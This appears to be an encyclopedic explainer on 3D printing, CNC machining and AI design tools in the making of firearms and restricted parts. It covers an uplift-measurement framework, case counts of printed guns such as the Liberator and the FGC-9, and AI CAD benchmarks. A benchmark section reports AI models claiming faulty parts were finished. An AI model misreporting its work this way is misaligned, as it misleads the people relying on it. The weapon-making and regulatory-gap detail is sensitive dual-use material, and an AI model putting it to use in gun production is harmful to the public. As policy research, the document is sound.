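# AI help and desktop fabrication in the making of weapons and restricted parts

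## What are desktop fabrication and AI design help?

Desktop fabrication means making physical parts from digital files with machines that a private person can own. The two main machines are the 3D printer, which builds an object layer by layer (additive manufacturing), and the small CNC (computer numerical control) machine, which cuts an object out of solid material. AI design help is a looser category that includes generative design programs, which propose shapes to fit a list of requirements; image-to-3D models, which turn a picture into a three-dimensional shape; and chatbots built on large language models, which can write the code for a drawing or explain to a beginner why a print failed.

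Inventors patented the first 3D printers in the 1980s. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026) attributes their later spread to expired patents, better machines and lower costs. Most of what people make with them is harmless. Arms-control specialists take an interest because governments have mainly controlled weapons and sensitive parts as physical goods. *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018) points out that people can email a design file instead, which authorities have trouble noticing. The recipient's machine then supplies some of the know-how that a workshop used to need. This became a public concern in 2013, when the files for a working printed handgun went online.

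### From a file to a bracket

Printing a shelf bracket, for example, takes four steps. First, the maker draws a three-dimensional model in computer-aided design (CAD) software or gets a design file from somebody who already has one. Second, because a printer can't work from a shape alone, a program called a slicer divides the model into thin layers and writes instructions for each one, including how the machine should move and how much material it should lay down. (DoITPoMS, a Cambridge teaching site, counts slicing and writing the instructions as separate steps.) Third, the printer builds the bracket. Fourth, the maker removes any temporary supports, may heat-treat, machine, polish or coat the piece, and then checks that it is sound.

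A CNC machine starts from the same sort of file but removes material instead of adding it. The maker begins with a block larger than the bracket, and the machine mills, turns or drills away the excess along planned tool movements, according to CustomPartNet's *Additive Manufacturing*, an engineering reference page. Machining is closer to carving stone, while Brockmann and Kelley compare printing to a sculptor adding lumps of clay.

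Printing wastes less material than cutting and can produce hollow or intricate forms that a cutting tool cannot. But printed parts vary in quality with the machine, the feedstock and the process, according to Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, and the defects can be hard to find. This hardly matters in a shelf bracket, but it may determine whether a part under heavy load is usable.

A person can get parts made without owning either machine, because manufacturing services make them to order from a customer's design file. Some of these firms may unknowingly produce items for military use, and may not know what checks the law requires.

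Cloud labs extend the same idea from parts to experiments. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes them as highly automated laboratories whose users design and run experiments from a web browser. A bill in the US Congress would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of these labs for biology, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by NSCEB, the commission Congress created to study biotechnology and national security.

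### What stands in a maker's way

Making a finished object takes more than a file and a printer. In Scientific American's *3-D Printers Could Help Spread Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who investigated printed small arms for the United Nations, named four requirements for a printed weapon: a digital blueprint, the printer, the material, and human labour to finish the job. He thought it very unlikely that anything would come out of the printer ready to use. His list covers the making itself, and adding what comes before and after gives seven barriers. Their strength varies by object, and most are close to zero for a shelf bracket.

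| Barrier | What it demands | Could a machine lower it? | Could an AI system lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting the object enough to persist | No | Design help does not supply a motive |
| Design | A workable design file | Only by making an existing file useful to more people | Yes, by proposing, adapting or correcting a design |
| Materials and regulated parts | Suitable stock, and any item whose sale the law restricts | Sometimes, where the maker can produce a part instead of buying it | Hardly; advice is not a supply |
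| Equipment | A printer or mill, or access to one | Yes, as prices fall | No |
| Practical skill | Setting up, noticing faults, finishing | Partly, through automation | Partly, through instruction and diagnosis |
| Testing | Learning whether the part works, and safely | Partly, because a second attempt is cheap | Partly, through simulation and explanation of failures |
| Avoiding detection | Not alerting sellers, neighbours or police | Partly, by replacing some purchases | Unclear; a hosted service may itself keep records |

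Access to a 3D printer is no longer much of an obstacle to simple work. According to the market-research firm CONTEXT, printers priced at $2,500 or less brought in 54% of all revenue from 3D printing systems in the first quarter of 2026, and their shipments rose 39% from a year earlier. China exported 2.46 million 3D printers in the first four months of 2026, an increase of 44.7%, according to Chinese state media figures in the trade column *AM Asia Watch*. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen find that more sophisticated designs still require experienced machinists to adjust the process and to inspect and finish the result, and that such people are scarce even in the defence industry.

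Some people have used 3D printing to try to avoid detection. *Printing Terror* (2024), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists four motives for right-wing extremists' use of printed firearms, one of which is that a legal purchase might alert the police. But someone who prints parts may still need to buy materials that can't be printed. Martin Pfeiffer, an anthropologist of nuclear war, granted in an interview with Scientific American that printing could give non-state groups "a smaller visibility footprint" for some tasks, but added that nobody can print the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb's core.

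The standard harmless example of AI design help is a seat-belt bracket at General Motors. The company wanted to replace a heavy bracket of eight components with something lighter. Its engineers gave the requirements to a generative design program, which offered many candidate shapes, and they printed the one they chose as a single piece. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, worried that software might also take over the skilled work whose difficulty once held back the development of uranium enrichment equipment. But at General Motors, engineers set the requirements and chose the shape. Knowing which requirements to state is also part of design, and an amateur may not know.

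Amateurs do better when the object tolerates errors. *FabDreamer* (2026) describes a system that helps people turn an image into a layered physical picture, with AI proposing how to divide the image into layers for a laser cutter. All ten novices who used it produced designs of three to five layers, and every design survived cutting and assembly. But a decorative landscape bears no load, and making one does not involve the barriers of testing, regulated parts or detection.

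### The skill that is not in the file

Practical skill is the hardest of the seven to judge because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so can be passed on in a document or a computer file.

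Some tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. *The Tribal Knowledge Crisis in AM*, a trade-press article, describes a part that looks flawless on screen but fails halfway through a build, for reasons that experienced operators know but manuals omit. Language models may be able to recover this kind of knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can infer the patterns behind experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps for novices.

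Some skills are manual and take practice. A scientist in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of what researchers want from AI in physical work, described things the eye cannot see and having to "train your muscle memory". Several participants who struggled with steadiness or attention imagined robotic help rather than better instructions. With a desktop machine, the user doesn't need a steady hand to shape a part, but still has to do the set-up and finishing.

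The most favourable result for guidance as a way to close that gap comes from *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), which tested a system named APEX in a cleanroom, a dust-free room where engineers make microscopic devices. APEX follows the user's work, announces the next action, corrects errors and confirms each step. Novices with APEX reached expert-level performance, while novices with only the operating manual could not complete a full coating procedure. This is a real effect on hands-on work, but few people who want to learn something today have only a manual, so the comparison doesn't show how much APEX adds to the other help they can get.

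### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Uplift is how much more often, faster or better people complete a task with AI than with the resources they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that some organisations instead mean any gain in human performance from AI, others mean help to bad actors specifically, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant the change in a model's own performance between versions. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of uplift unless it specifies the people, the task, the measure of success and the comparison.

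Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A value of 1 means no gain. If people without AI never succeed and people with AI sometimes do, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the system has given somebody a new ability. The ratio should be reported with the underlying rates, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, even though success is ten times as common in the second case.

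The measured benefit of AI help depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people without AI should still have web search, documentation and the other tools normally open to them, since withholding those would make the AI look more useful than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on uplift, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and half also had leading language models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the control group had been denied the internet, the researchers would have attributed whatever the AI group learned from YouTube to the models.

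The trial does not prove that AI help is worthless. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that such trials measure the user's ability to work with a model as well as the model itself, and may understate what practised users could do. For instance, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image. The models date from mid-2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones. The trial also tested biology work with living cells, which is quite different from finishing a printed part.

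Internet access has nonetheless become the usual baseline for comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, used it in a study with 527 red teams, meaning participants who play attackers. This baseline is getting harder to keep constant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) observes that search engines now build AI into their results and that members of a control group can consult a chatbot after hours. Some evaluators have tried to restrict the comparison to online resources as they stood in 2023.

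Many resources for fabrication already exist, including finished design files, video lessons and forums where hobbyists diagnose one another's failures. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* places printed weapons on the periphery of the illicit arms trade, but says that knowledge spread online has already reduced the barriers to making them. Repeating a popular tutorial adds nothing to these resources, so a chatbot provides uplift only when it solves a problem the tutorials do not cover for someone who could not have solved it otherwise.

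The printer complicates the comparison, because millions of people now have one. For them, the uplift from AI is whatever it adds to the printer and other resources they already had. Somebody with no printer may be unable to use the same AI advice. Robert Shaw, a colleague of Dalnoki-Veress at Middlebury, warned in 2019 that printing and AI together could make it much easier to build weapons covertly. His warning depends on whether the two technologies lower different barriers, so that together they matter more than the sum of their separate effects. A person who lacks both a design and the means to make it gains little from either technology alone and perhaps a great deal from the pair. If a good design file is already in circulation, the printer may be nearly all a person needs, which would make AI design help redundant. Neither technology may help much where the main obstacle is a regulated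 material or a final test.

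## What does the record of 3D-printed firearms show?

Printed guns provide the longest record of how desktop fabrication affects the barriers to acquiring a weapon. The record begins in 2013, years before chatbots could help with a design, so it also shows what people managed without AI.

People made guns at home long before 3D printers existed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the Polish resistance built submachine guns in an underground Warsaw workshop during the Second World War, and that South American insurgents later made thousands of copies of a Swedish model. It also cites a 2018 report that privately made firearms, which are made outside a licensed factory and usually have no serial number, accounted for roughly 80% of the guns used in crime in the United Kingdom in 2011 and 2012. Printing may have allowed people with no workshop or training in metalwork to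 make guns too.

### The Liberator

Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, designed the first gun made almost entirely on a 3D printer and called it the Liberator. His organisation, Defense Distributed, put the files online on 5 May 2013, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week, two reporters from a British newspaper had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. An Israeli television crew took an assembled Liberator into parliament. Newspapers and politicians warned of hijackings. A long legal dispute also began over whether posting such a file counts as an export.

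*Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the American gun-control group Everytown, describes the gun as a single-shot weapon that broke after a few rounds and was "more of a theoretical threat than a practical one". Dass (2024) reports in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* that police forces that test-fired it still judged it potentially lethal. In *Printing Insecurity?*, Walther (2014) concluded that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns, but that the technology should continue to be monitored.

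After May 2013, people with a printer no longer needed to know how to design a gun, but few of those 100,000 downloads seem to have led to guns that police later found. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases worldwide between 2014 and August 2023, and fully printed guns like the Liberator appeared in only 14 of them. Dass found none in his far-right cases. Downloading a file is free, and many people presumably did it out of curiosity or to make a political point. The design also has limited value to criminals who can get better guns.

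### The FGC-9 and regulated parts

Later designers got better results by printing only part of the gun. The parts they printed depended largely on local law. US federal law requires a serial number on one component, the frame or receiver, and most printed guns found there combine a printed frame with factory-made parts. Such guns appeared in 87 of the 186 cases, more than any other kind. They are much rarer in Europe, where countries such as Germany and Switzerland also control other essential components, including the barrel.

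The FGC-9, released in March 2020, was a response to those European rules. Its German designer, Jacob Duygu, published under a pseudonym and wanted anyone in Europe to be able to make a gun regardless of the law. An earlier homemade design had required factory-made parts or extensive machining. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the FGC-9 used no component that European law regulates and came with a detailed guide for readers outside the United States. The design therefore lowered the barrier posed by regulated parts, and the guide somewhat reduced the practical skill needed.

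It soon became the printed gun that police outside the United States encountered most often. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found it in 46 cases. In the Combating Terrorism Center's collection of far-right cases, somebody clearly tried to make or obtain a printed gun in 23, and this was the chosen model in at least 15 of those.

The timing of cases is also consistent with the FGC-9 having had an effect. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year worldwide until 2020, then a steep rise from 2021. They suggest that police forces began to publicise such cases more, the online community grew, and the guns became more reliable. Dass adds cheaper printers and the pandemic lockdowns, which sent more people into online forums. These changes all happened within about two years, so the case numbers can't show how much of the rise came from the FGC-9.

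The FGC-9's use in war is better evidence that the design works. The Combating Terrorism Center calls printed guns, the FGC-9 in particular, an essential part of the armed resistance to Myanmar's military government. It says resistance fighters use them in ambushes because they are affordable and easy to make. Schaufelbühl and colleagues more cautiously mention reports of the FGC-9's use and a video that allegedly shows it in combat. Chechen fighters similarly used homemade submachine guns in the 1990s to ambush soldiers and take their factory-made weapons.

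Case counts almost completely miss insurgents' use of printed guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues recorded only four cases from conflict zones, covering Myanmar, Ukraine and Syria, so an insurgency that arms its fighters with printed guns may add no more to the total than one pistol found in a bedroom. Insurgent use is a limited guide to other settings, though, because an armed movement can give the difficult work to its most capable members and has few other sources of weapons. A lone attacker in a rich country often has no skilled help and has more ways to get weapons.

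### The killing of Brian Thompson

In June 2024 the Combating Terrorism Center noted that the political assassinations people had feared in 2013 had not happened. That December a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. Police said the killer had probably used a 3D-printed gun, and Everytown describes the weapon as homemade, with a printed frame and silencer.

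In August 2026, Luigi Mangione pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges and told the court, "I used a 3-D printer to make part of a gun" (Good Morning America, 2026). The judge set his sentencing for 18 December 2026, according to Axios' *Luigi Mangione admits killing UnitedHealthcare CEO* (2026), while Mangione continued to fight separate state charges.

The case shows that one person can print part of a gun in private and use the gun in a planned killing, but not that he needed the printer. Most American adults can buy a gun legally, as Everytown itself notes, so in the United States the advantage of printing one is often that it has no serial number and requires no background check. The killing is therefore stronger evidence about how printing helps people avoid detection than about how it helps them get guns. Printing gave only incomplete protection from detection, since police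 still identified a suspect.

### Counting the guns

The most quoted American figure is the number of privately made firearms that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities. It rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). The Justice Department did not specify how many came from 3D printers, and the total also includes guns made from kits, which online retailers sold as nearly finished parts until a 2022 federal rule brought them under the same regulations as ordinary firearms.

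Everytown argues that people who once bought kits have turned to printing. If so, the number of printed guns could be growing quickly even in years when the total barely changes. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, has written that investigators "increasingly encountered" printed guns, without giving a number. The Justice Department's inspector general had asked the ATF in December 2021 to track them better. Police may also miss some printed guns by mistaking them for toys or replicas.

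The number of guns recovered also doesn't measure how many were used in shootings. Between 2016 and 2021 the ATF received about 45,240 reports of suspected privately made firearms. Of these, 692, or about 1.5%, came from investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. The rest came from cases ranging from other violent crimes to searches in which police happened to find a gun.

Canada's figures have the same limitation. Police in Ontario submitted five privately made firearms to the province's tracing programme in 2020, 51 in 2021, 63 in 2022 and 213 in 2023. These numbers are small compared with the American ones, but they grew faster.

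The best figures for Europe and Australia come from Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who collected reports of individual cases. They found 70 cases in the United States, 45 in Europe (including ten each in Great Britain and the Netherlands), 40 in Canada and 15 in Australia. Per 100,000 people, Canada had about 0.10 cases, Australia 0.06, the United States 0.02 and most European countries less than 0.01. The high rates in Canada and Australia would fit the idea that people print guns mainly where they have trouble buying them, but the low rates in most of Europe don't. The researchers warn that the differences partly reflect how readily each country's police publish their cases and which languages the team searched in.

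A single case can involve anything from one part to an arsenal. Australian officers seized 21 printed guns from one home in Perth in 2024, more than the number of Australian cases in the study. More recent counts suggest that cases have continued. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, counted at least 80 cases worldwide between 2018 and August 2025 that involved young people, mostly in their teens and early twenties. The Daily Excelsior's *3D-printed guns, like one allegedly used to kill a healthcare CEO* puts 36% of the world's 2023 arrests over printed guns in the United States, 34% in Canada, 10% in the United Kingdom and 8% in Australia.

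### Extremists: many arrests, very few attacks

Researchers have studied extremists more closely than other users, although most people caught with printed guns are ordinary criminals. Of the 165 cases Dass collected, 60% were criminal and 15% were linked to terrorism. *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) also describes printing guns as primarily a criminal enterprise, while listing terrorist plots in six countries. Most of the terrorism cases involve the far right. Jihadists were still at an early stage with the technology in January 2026, according to GNET (2026).

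All these studies draw on public reports. A researcher for the Combating Terrorism Center's study read newspapers in six languages every day and added court records, police documents and the perpetrators' own writings. A case needed a far-right motive and a clear intention to use printing for guns or accessories, but possession of the files was enough. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It* (Pauwels and Herbach, 2024) covers far-right cases in Europe involving any kind of gun and looks at how people acquired them. It is the only one of the four collections that can be used to compare printing with other sources of guns.

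| Collection | What it covers | Period | Cases | How far they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Printed guns and parts, any motive | 2014 to August 2023 | 186 | 164 seizures; 8 in which a gun went off, by design or accident |
| Dass | Arrests, raids and finds of printed guns or parts, any motive | 2013 to March 2024 | 165 | Among far-right cases, 1 in which the suspect fired the gun and 19 that police stopped first |
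| Combating Terrorism Center at West Point | Far-right cases worldwide, including possession of files | January 2017 to June 2024 | 35 | 22 attempts to make or acquire a gun; 12 with files only; 19 tied to a violent plot |
| Pauwels and Herbach | Far-right cases in Europe with any firearm | January 2019 to April 2024 | 118 | 17 involved printing; 10 produced a gun or a part |

The collections overlap heavily, so their totals can't be added together. They also define success differently. The Combating Terrorism Center's article gives 22 attempts in its findings but 23 elsewhere, and its 19 violent plots range from plans to damage property to plans for mass murder.

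The one completed attack that appears throughout this literature took place in Halle, Germany, in 2019, when Stephan Balliet failed to force his way into a synagogue and then killed two people nearby. Dass calls it the first terrorist attack with firearms that had printed components, and says that a malfunction reduced the number of casualties. But Schaufelbühl and colleagues write that early reports of printed guns in the attack were false and that news outlets corrected them. Both could be partly right if Balliet had made guns with printed parts but did not fire them. The Combating Terrorism Center's detailed account relies on the inventory in his manifesto, which is better evidence of what he owned than of what he used. Without Halle, the record contains very few successful far-right attacks with printed guns.

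A second American case has a similar problem. In 2020 Steven Carrillo, an air force sergeant with links to an anti-government movement, killed two officers in California. He had bought a small printed part that makes a semi-automatic rifle fire continuously. Everytown says he used it in the attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center left Carrillo out of its collection because court documents and news reports didn't specify whether he had. The Center's more cautious approach is better, since buying the part doesn't prove that he used it.

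Dass credits law enforcement with stopping 19 of the far-right suspects he studied before they could fire. Some of their guns might have worked, so the many arrests are not evidence that the guns failed. But the number of arrests overstates how many extremists can make a gun. The United Kingdom has nine of the 35 cases in the Combating Terrorism Center's collection, more than any other country, partly because British prosecutors readily use terrorism law against people who only possess the files. One of the nine men had tried to print a gun and never made anything resembling one.

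Of Pauwels and Herbach's 118 cases, 41 involved at least one gun or imitation gun that the person had acquired legally, often with a sport-shooting licence. Fifteen involved the black market or smuggling, twelve involved theft, and another fifteen involved homemade guns that were not printed. Printing appears in 17 cases, but that figure includes people who had only searched for or shared designs, so it overstates how common printing was compared with the black market. Ten people or groups produced something, in some cases only a component.

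### Did the need for skill disappear?

This history can be read as evidence that free files and cheap printers have steadily removed the need for skill. The guns have improved from a pistol that broke after a few shots to semi-automatic weapons that insurgents take into combat. The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that printing has significantly lowered the cost and skill of making a gun, and that the best results can rival factory-made ones. The age of some makers also supports this reading. Police found a 14-year-old in Detroit and a 16-year-old in Utica, New York, who were each allegedly running a printed-gun business from home.

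The other reading is that the remaining steps and the availability of guns that are easier to get have kept the effect small. GNET (2022) examined nine extremist cases and found that printing a gun still took considerable time and effort. Dass agrees and adds that the gun's quality depends heavily on its maker's skill and experience. He argues that jihadist groups have mostly ignored the technology for these reasons, and because they can get ordinary guns through smugglers in the Middle East and North Africa, where they are strongest.

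Ammunition is another obstacle. A printed gun is useless without it, and in the European Union only authorised people may manufacture either guns or ammunition. An alleged anarchist whom Italian police arrested in March 2024 had made an FGC-9 and was also trying to make his own ammunition. This suggests that he could not easily buy it, though one case can't show how often people have this problem.

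Prices give a more general indication of the skill required. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four sales, all in Europe, in which sellers asked between €900 and €2,500 for an FGC-9. The Combating Terrorism Center gives a similar range and puts the cost of making one far lower. Few buyers would pay several times the production cost if anybody could make the gun over a weekend, as Balliet claimed of his own weapons. Part of the markup must cover the seller's risk of prison, but some of it is probably payment for work that the buyer can't or won't do. These prices are still lower than the roughly £5,000 that Dass gives for a gun on the European black market.

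This suggests that skill has become less of a barrier to using printed guns than to making them. One competent maker can supply many customers who have never used a printer, so a count of the people who could finish a gun alone would leave out many who could get one. In New York State, police recovered more than 100 printed guns from one man. The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it* describes three men who in 2023 became the first people in the United Kingdom convicted of trying to supply printed guns to other criminal groups.

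The first reading is right about the direction of change, at least since 2020, and the evidence for it is strongest where other guns are hard to get. The second better describes the size of the effect so far. Even among European far-right extremists, who are unusually interested in printed guns, about four times as many cases involve legally acquired weapons as successful printing. In at least six of the Combating Terrorism Center's cases, the people who wanted a printed gun already had a conventional one.

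### What the online communities supplied

Groups of volunteers designed and tested all of these guns, rewrote the instructions, and then helped strangers who got stuck. Most of these volunteers are hobbyists and gun-rights supporters in the United States, where their activity is usually legal. The designs, instructions and advice they gave away are the baseline for judging any help from AI.

Online communities have shared more than 1,000 different design files in about 2,100 places online, according to Everytown's account of a 2023 study. (The Combating Terrorism Center gives 2,100 as the number of different designs, but it may have misread the same study.) Sharing accelerated in 2019 and grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022, with a shift towards more reliable kinds of gun. When large platforms restricted the files, the communities moved to other platforms.

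The volunteers also did much of the testing. An amateur who designs a gun alone must find out by trial whether it is safe to fire. In these communities, members build an unreleased design and report what went wrong, and the designer corrects it, so people who download the final version benefit from those failures. Many rounds of this improved both the designs and the instructions. Some of the tacit knowledge that a gunsmith would once have taught in person was written down in documents that anyone could read.

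Forum members answered questions, which documents cannot do. GNET found that at least one extremist had joined the leading forum and received guidance there on his firearms and explosives, apparently without the moderators realising who he was. Greek police broke up a group of four men, aged 19 and 20, who had received information from outsiders on how to make guns. In an earlier case from another hobby, a member of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba asked remote-controlled aircraft enthusiasts in 2002 for technical advice about a drone.

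Sources disagree about the politics of these communities. Everytown portrays them as full of extremist sentiment and quotes violent, racist posts that Duygu wrote anonymously. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a mostly lawful hobby and notes that many of its best-known figures have denounced the far right's use of their designs. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a small group of extremists can learn from a large forum of hobbyists. Hobbyists and extremists could both get help there, which is the important fact for the question of barriers.

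Designs and advice are already free, so most people would gain little from an AI system that offered the same things. A chatbot might make a larger difference to those who don't want to ask other people. Contact with others has often exposed people who tried to make or buy guns. A German maker tried to sell an FGC-9 to an undercover police officer, and a British 17-year-old who was plotting a murder discussed buying one with another undercover officer. Some of the Finnish neo-Nazis whom police arrested in 2023 had posted pictures of themselves with their printed guns. Someone who relied on a chatbot would need fewer such conversations, although the company that runs it could have a record of every question.

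## What can AI do for the design and making of physical parts?

As of late 2026, AI systems help with four jobs in ordinary fabrication. They write design files from a description, turn pictures into three-dimensional shapes, advise on whether and how a machine can make a part, and monitor or run the machine. Progress has been uneven. A model released in November nearly doubled its predecessor's score on a test that includes rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. But in an October test of working mechanisms, conducted in simulation, the best model solved only five of the 15 hardest tasks.

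### From a description to a design file

Chatbots usually design a part by writing a program. For a shelf bracket, the program might create a plate, add a second at right angles and cut the screw holes. Software called a geometry kernel runs these steps and builds an exact solid, which the user can save as a design file. The dimensions have names in the program, so a user who wants a longer bracket can change one number and run it again. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, contrasts this with earlier AI tools, which produced only an outer shape with inevitably wrong dimensions.

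Commercial design software now includes this kind of help. Autodesk's assistant can now turn plain-language requests into actions in its design program Fusion, according to Krenisky's *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era* (2026). The company is also training models on design data, and has demonstrated one adding a handle to a power drill. It told the trade magazine Develop3D that training data is scarce because the internet has no collection of designs comparable to its text and images. Amateurs can use general-purpose models. *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* (Scheffers, 2026) describes a digital clock made by someone who isn't a mechanical engineer, and who had language models design the case "somewhat-successfully".

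Benchmark results from early 2026 are already out of date. In May, *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) called the problem "largely unsolved beyond basic geometry". *BenchCAD* (2026), a collection of 17,900 part programs from 106 industrial families, found leading models weak on small details and on making edits faithfully. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 0.835 with tools on BenchCAD 2.1, which has the same name but different tasks, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, describes the core test of BenchCAD 2.1 as 100 cases, including rebuilding parts and assemblies from drawings and wiring circuit boards. But a drawing already contains most of the design decisions, so a high score on such tasks is weaker evidence of what AI can do for a beginner who has only a vague idea of what is needed.

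*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight older models, of the GPT-5.2 generation, on 300 parts. The models wrote 2,400 programs. Of these, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those met every requirement the benchmark checked. The models did much better when they had an existing design to edit. In 1,071 cases a model succeeded at editing but failed at designing from nothing, while the reverse happened in 231. Adding a separate piece almost always worked, but changing a part built from several joined or cut pieces worked less than half the time, because the change had to leave everything around it intact.

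AI design help may still be useful when design files are free. It may be most useful to someone who has a file that almost fits, such as a hobbyist whose phone stand file was made for a slightly different phone.

Beginners also need to know when a design is wrong, and a flange with its bolt holes slightly out of place looks finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured how often AI models reported faulty parts as done. The test used 13 parts, including washers, flanges and brackets, and each dimension had a tolerance, the amount by which it could differ from the requested value. When models had one attempt and no measurements, in 14.1% of attempts they produced a valid solid and reported the part done, but it had at least one error. The rate fell to 3.2% when the software refused to accept such a report until the model had received measurements of its final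 version. With the same measurements but no such rule, the rate was 9%. The four models were also older ones, and the parts were simple.

### From a picture to a shape

Image-to-3D models have to infer the side of the object that the picture doesn't show. Many work in two stages: an encoder builds a rough version out of small cubes, and a decoder turns it into a detailed surface. Developers train these systems mainly on images, so the models produce a convincing appearance more reliably than walls of even thickness or holes that go all the way through.

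To examine the consequences for printing, Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMesh*, took 120 popular designs from Thingiverse, a file-sharing website for hobbyists, and used a leading generator to rebuild each object from a single image. Two experts compared the copies with the originals and found more than one kind of flaw in 94 of the 120. About two-thirds had stray bumps or fragments, nearly half lacked a necessary opening, and 13.5% had moving joints fused solid.

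One mug in the paper had a sealed lid. With the researchers' tool, the user can paint over the lid and ask for a hole, and the model regenerates the mug. In two studies, with 12 participants, novices found and repaired visible flaws like this. The tool doesn't attempt to fix fused joints, because hinges and interlocking parts need precise clearances.

Better generators will probably remove many of these flaws, but a picture also leaves out information. A photograph of a clock doesn't show the gears behind the dial. Image-to-3D therefore works well for figurines and ornaments, but much less well for anything with a mechanism inside.

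### Advice on whether and how to make a part

A part can print well and still be wrong for its job. A phone holder, for example, may soften in a hot car. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Du, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool for this problem. The user uploads a shape and describes its purpose in ordinary words. Conventional software looks for features that are hard to print, a database links uses to suitable materials, and a language model combines the two into a recommendation.

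In 96 physical trials, 75% of the parts printed successfully, and 88.9% of those suited their task, so about two-thirds of all trials produced a usable part. With the database, one small model chose an appropriate material 90% of the time, compared with 37.5% when it relied only on its training.

Other systems change the design itself. Slicing programs can already warn that a surface overhangs too steeply to print without support beneath it, but a person has to fix the problem. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to a language model and tested it on a birdhouse. Raw design files worked poorly as input because they contain long lists of numbers that don't show what each surface is for or which surfaces touch. The researchers therefore converted the files into a short description of each surface and its neighbours. The system then correctly identified the birdhouse's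 overhangs and proposed physically valid corrections.

An AI system can also inspect the printer's instructions just before a print starts. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several models. One extracts the settings, another looks up the recommended ranges in the manuals, and a third gives a verdict after ordinary software has compared the two. This method identified the outcome correctly for 87.5% of 200 test prints, compared with 59.5% for the best single model. Most of its errors were false alarms about sound parts.

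None of these studies compared its tool with the tutorials and forums that beginners already use, so the uplift remains unknown.

### Monitoring and running the machine

An early system called LLM-3D Print photographed each layer as the printer finished it, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, checked the photographs for faults and adjusted the following layers. Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026) report in *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* that a sample printed with the system withstood five times the peak load of a sample of the same design printed without it.

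The researchers' own study used a low-cost printer that fuses powder with a laser. They tuned it by hand for one material, over about 15 batches. For later materials, a Claude Fable model read the strength tests from earlier builds and proposed settings for the next one. Within a few rounds, the samples reached strengths comparable to the manufacturers' published figures. People still did the physical work. They spent several months assembling the printer from a kit, and they also cleaned powder off the parts and broke samples in a laboratory testing machine. The AI depended on measurements from that testing machine, and few hobbyists have access to one.

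Mistakes are harder to correct in CNC machining, because material can't be put back once the cutter has removed it. Someone has to decide which side to approach the block from, which cutter to use and in what order to cut, and then calculate every movement. *MillBill* (2026) divides this work between a language model, which makes the choices that require workshop knowledge, and conventional software, which calculates the movements, simulates the cut and returns any errors for correction.

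The paper tested the system on 100 parts from a public design library. It scored each result by the share of the surface that came within a tenth of a millimetre of the design, again in simulation:

| System | Surface within tolerance |
|---|---|
| MillBill, with a mid-sized open model | 97.4% |
| MillBill's conventional software with a standard plan and no language model | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own tool movements | 94.3% |
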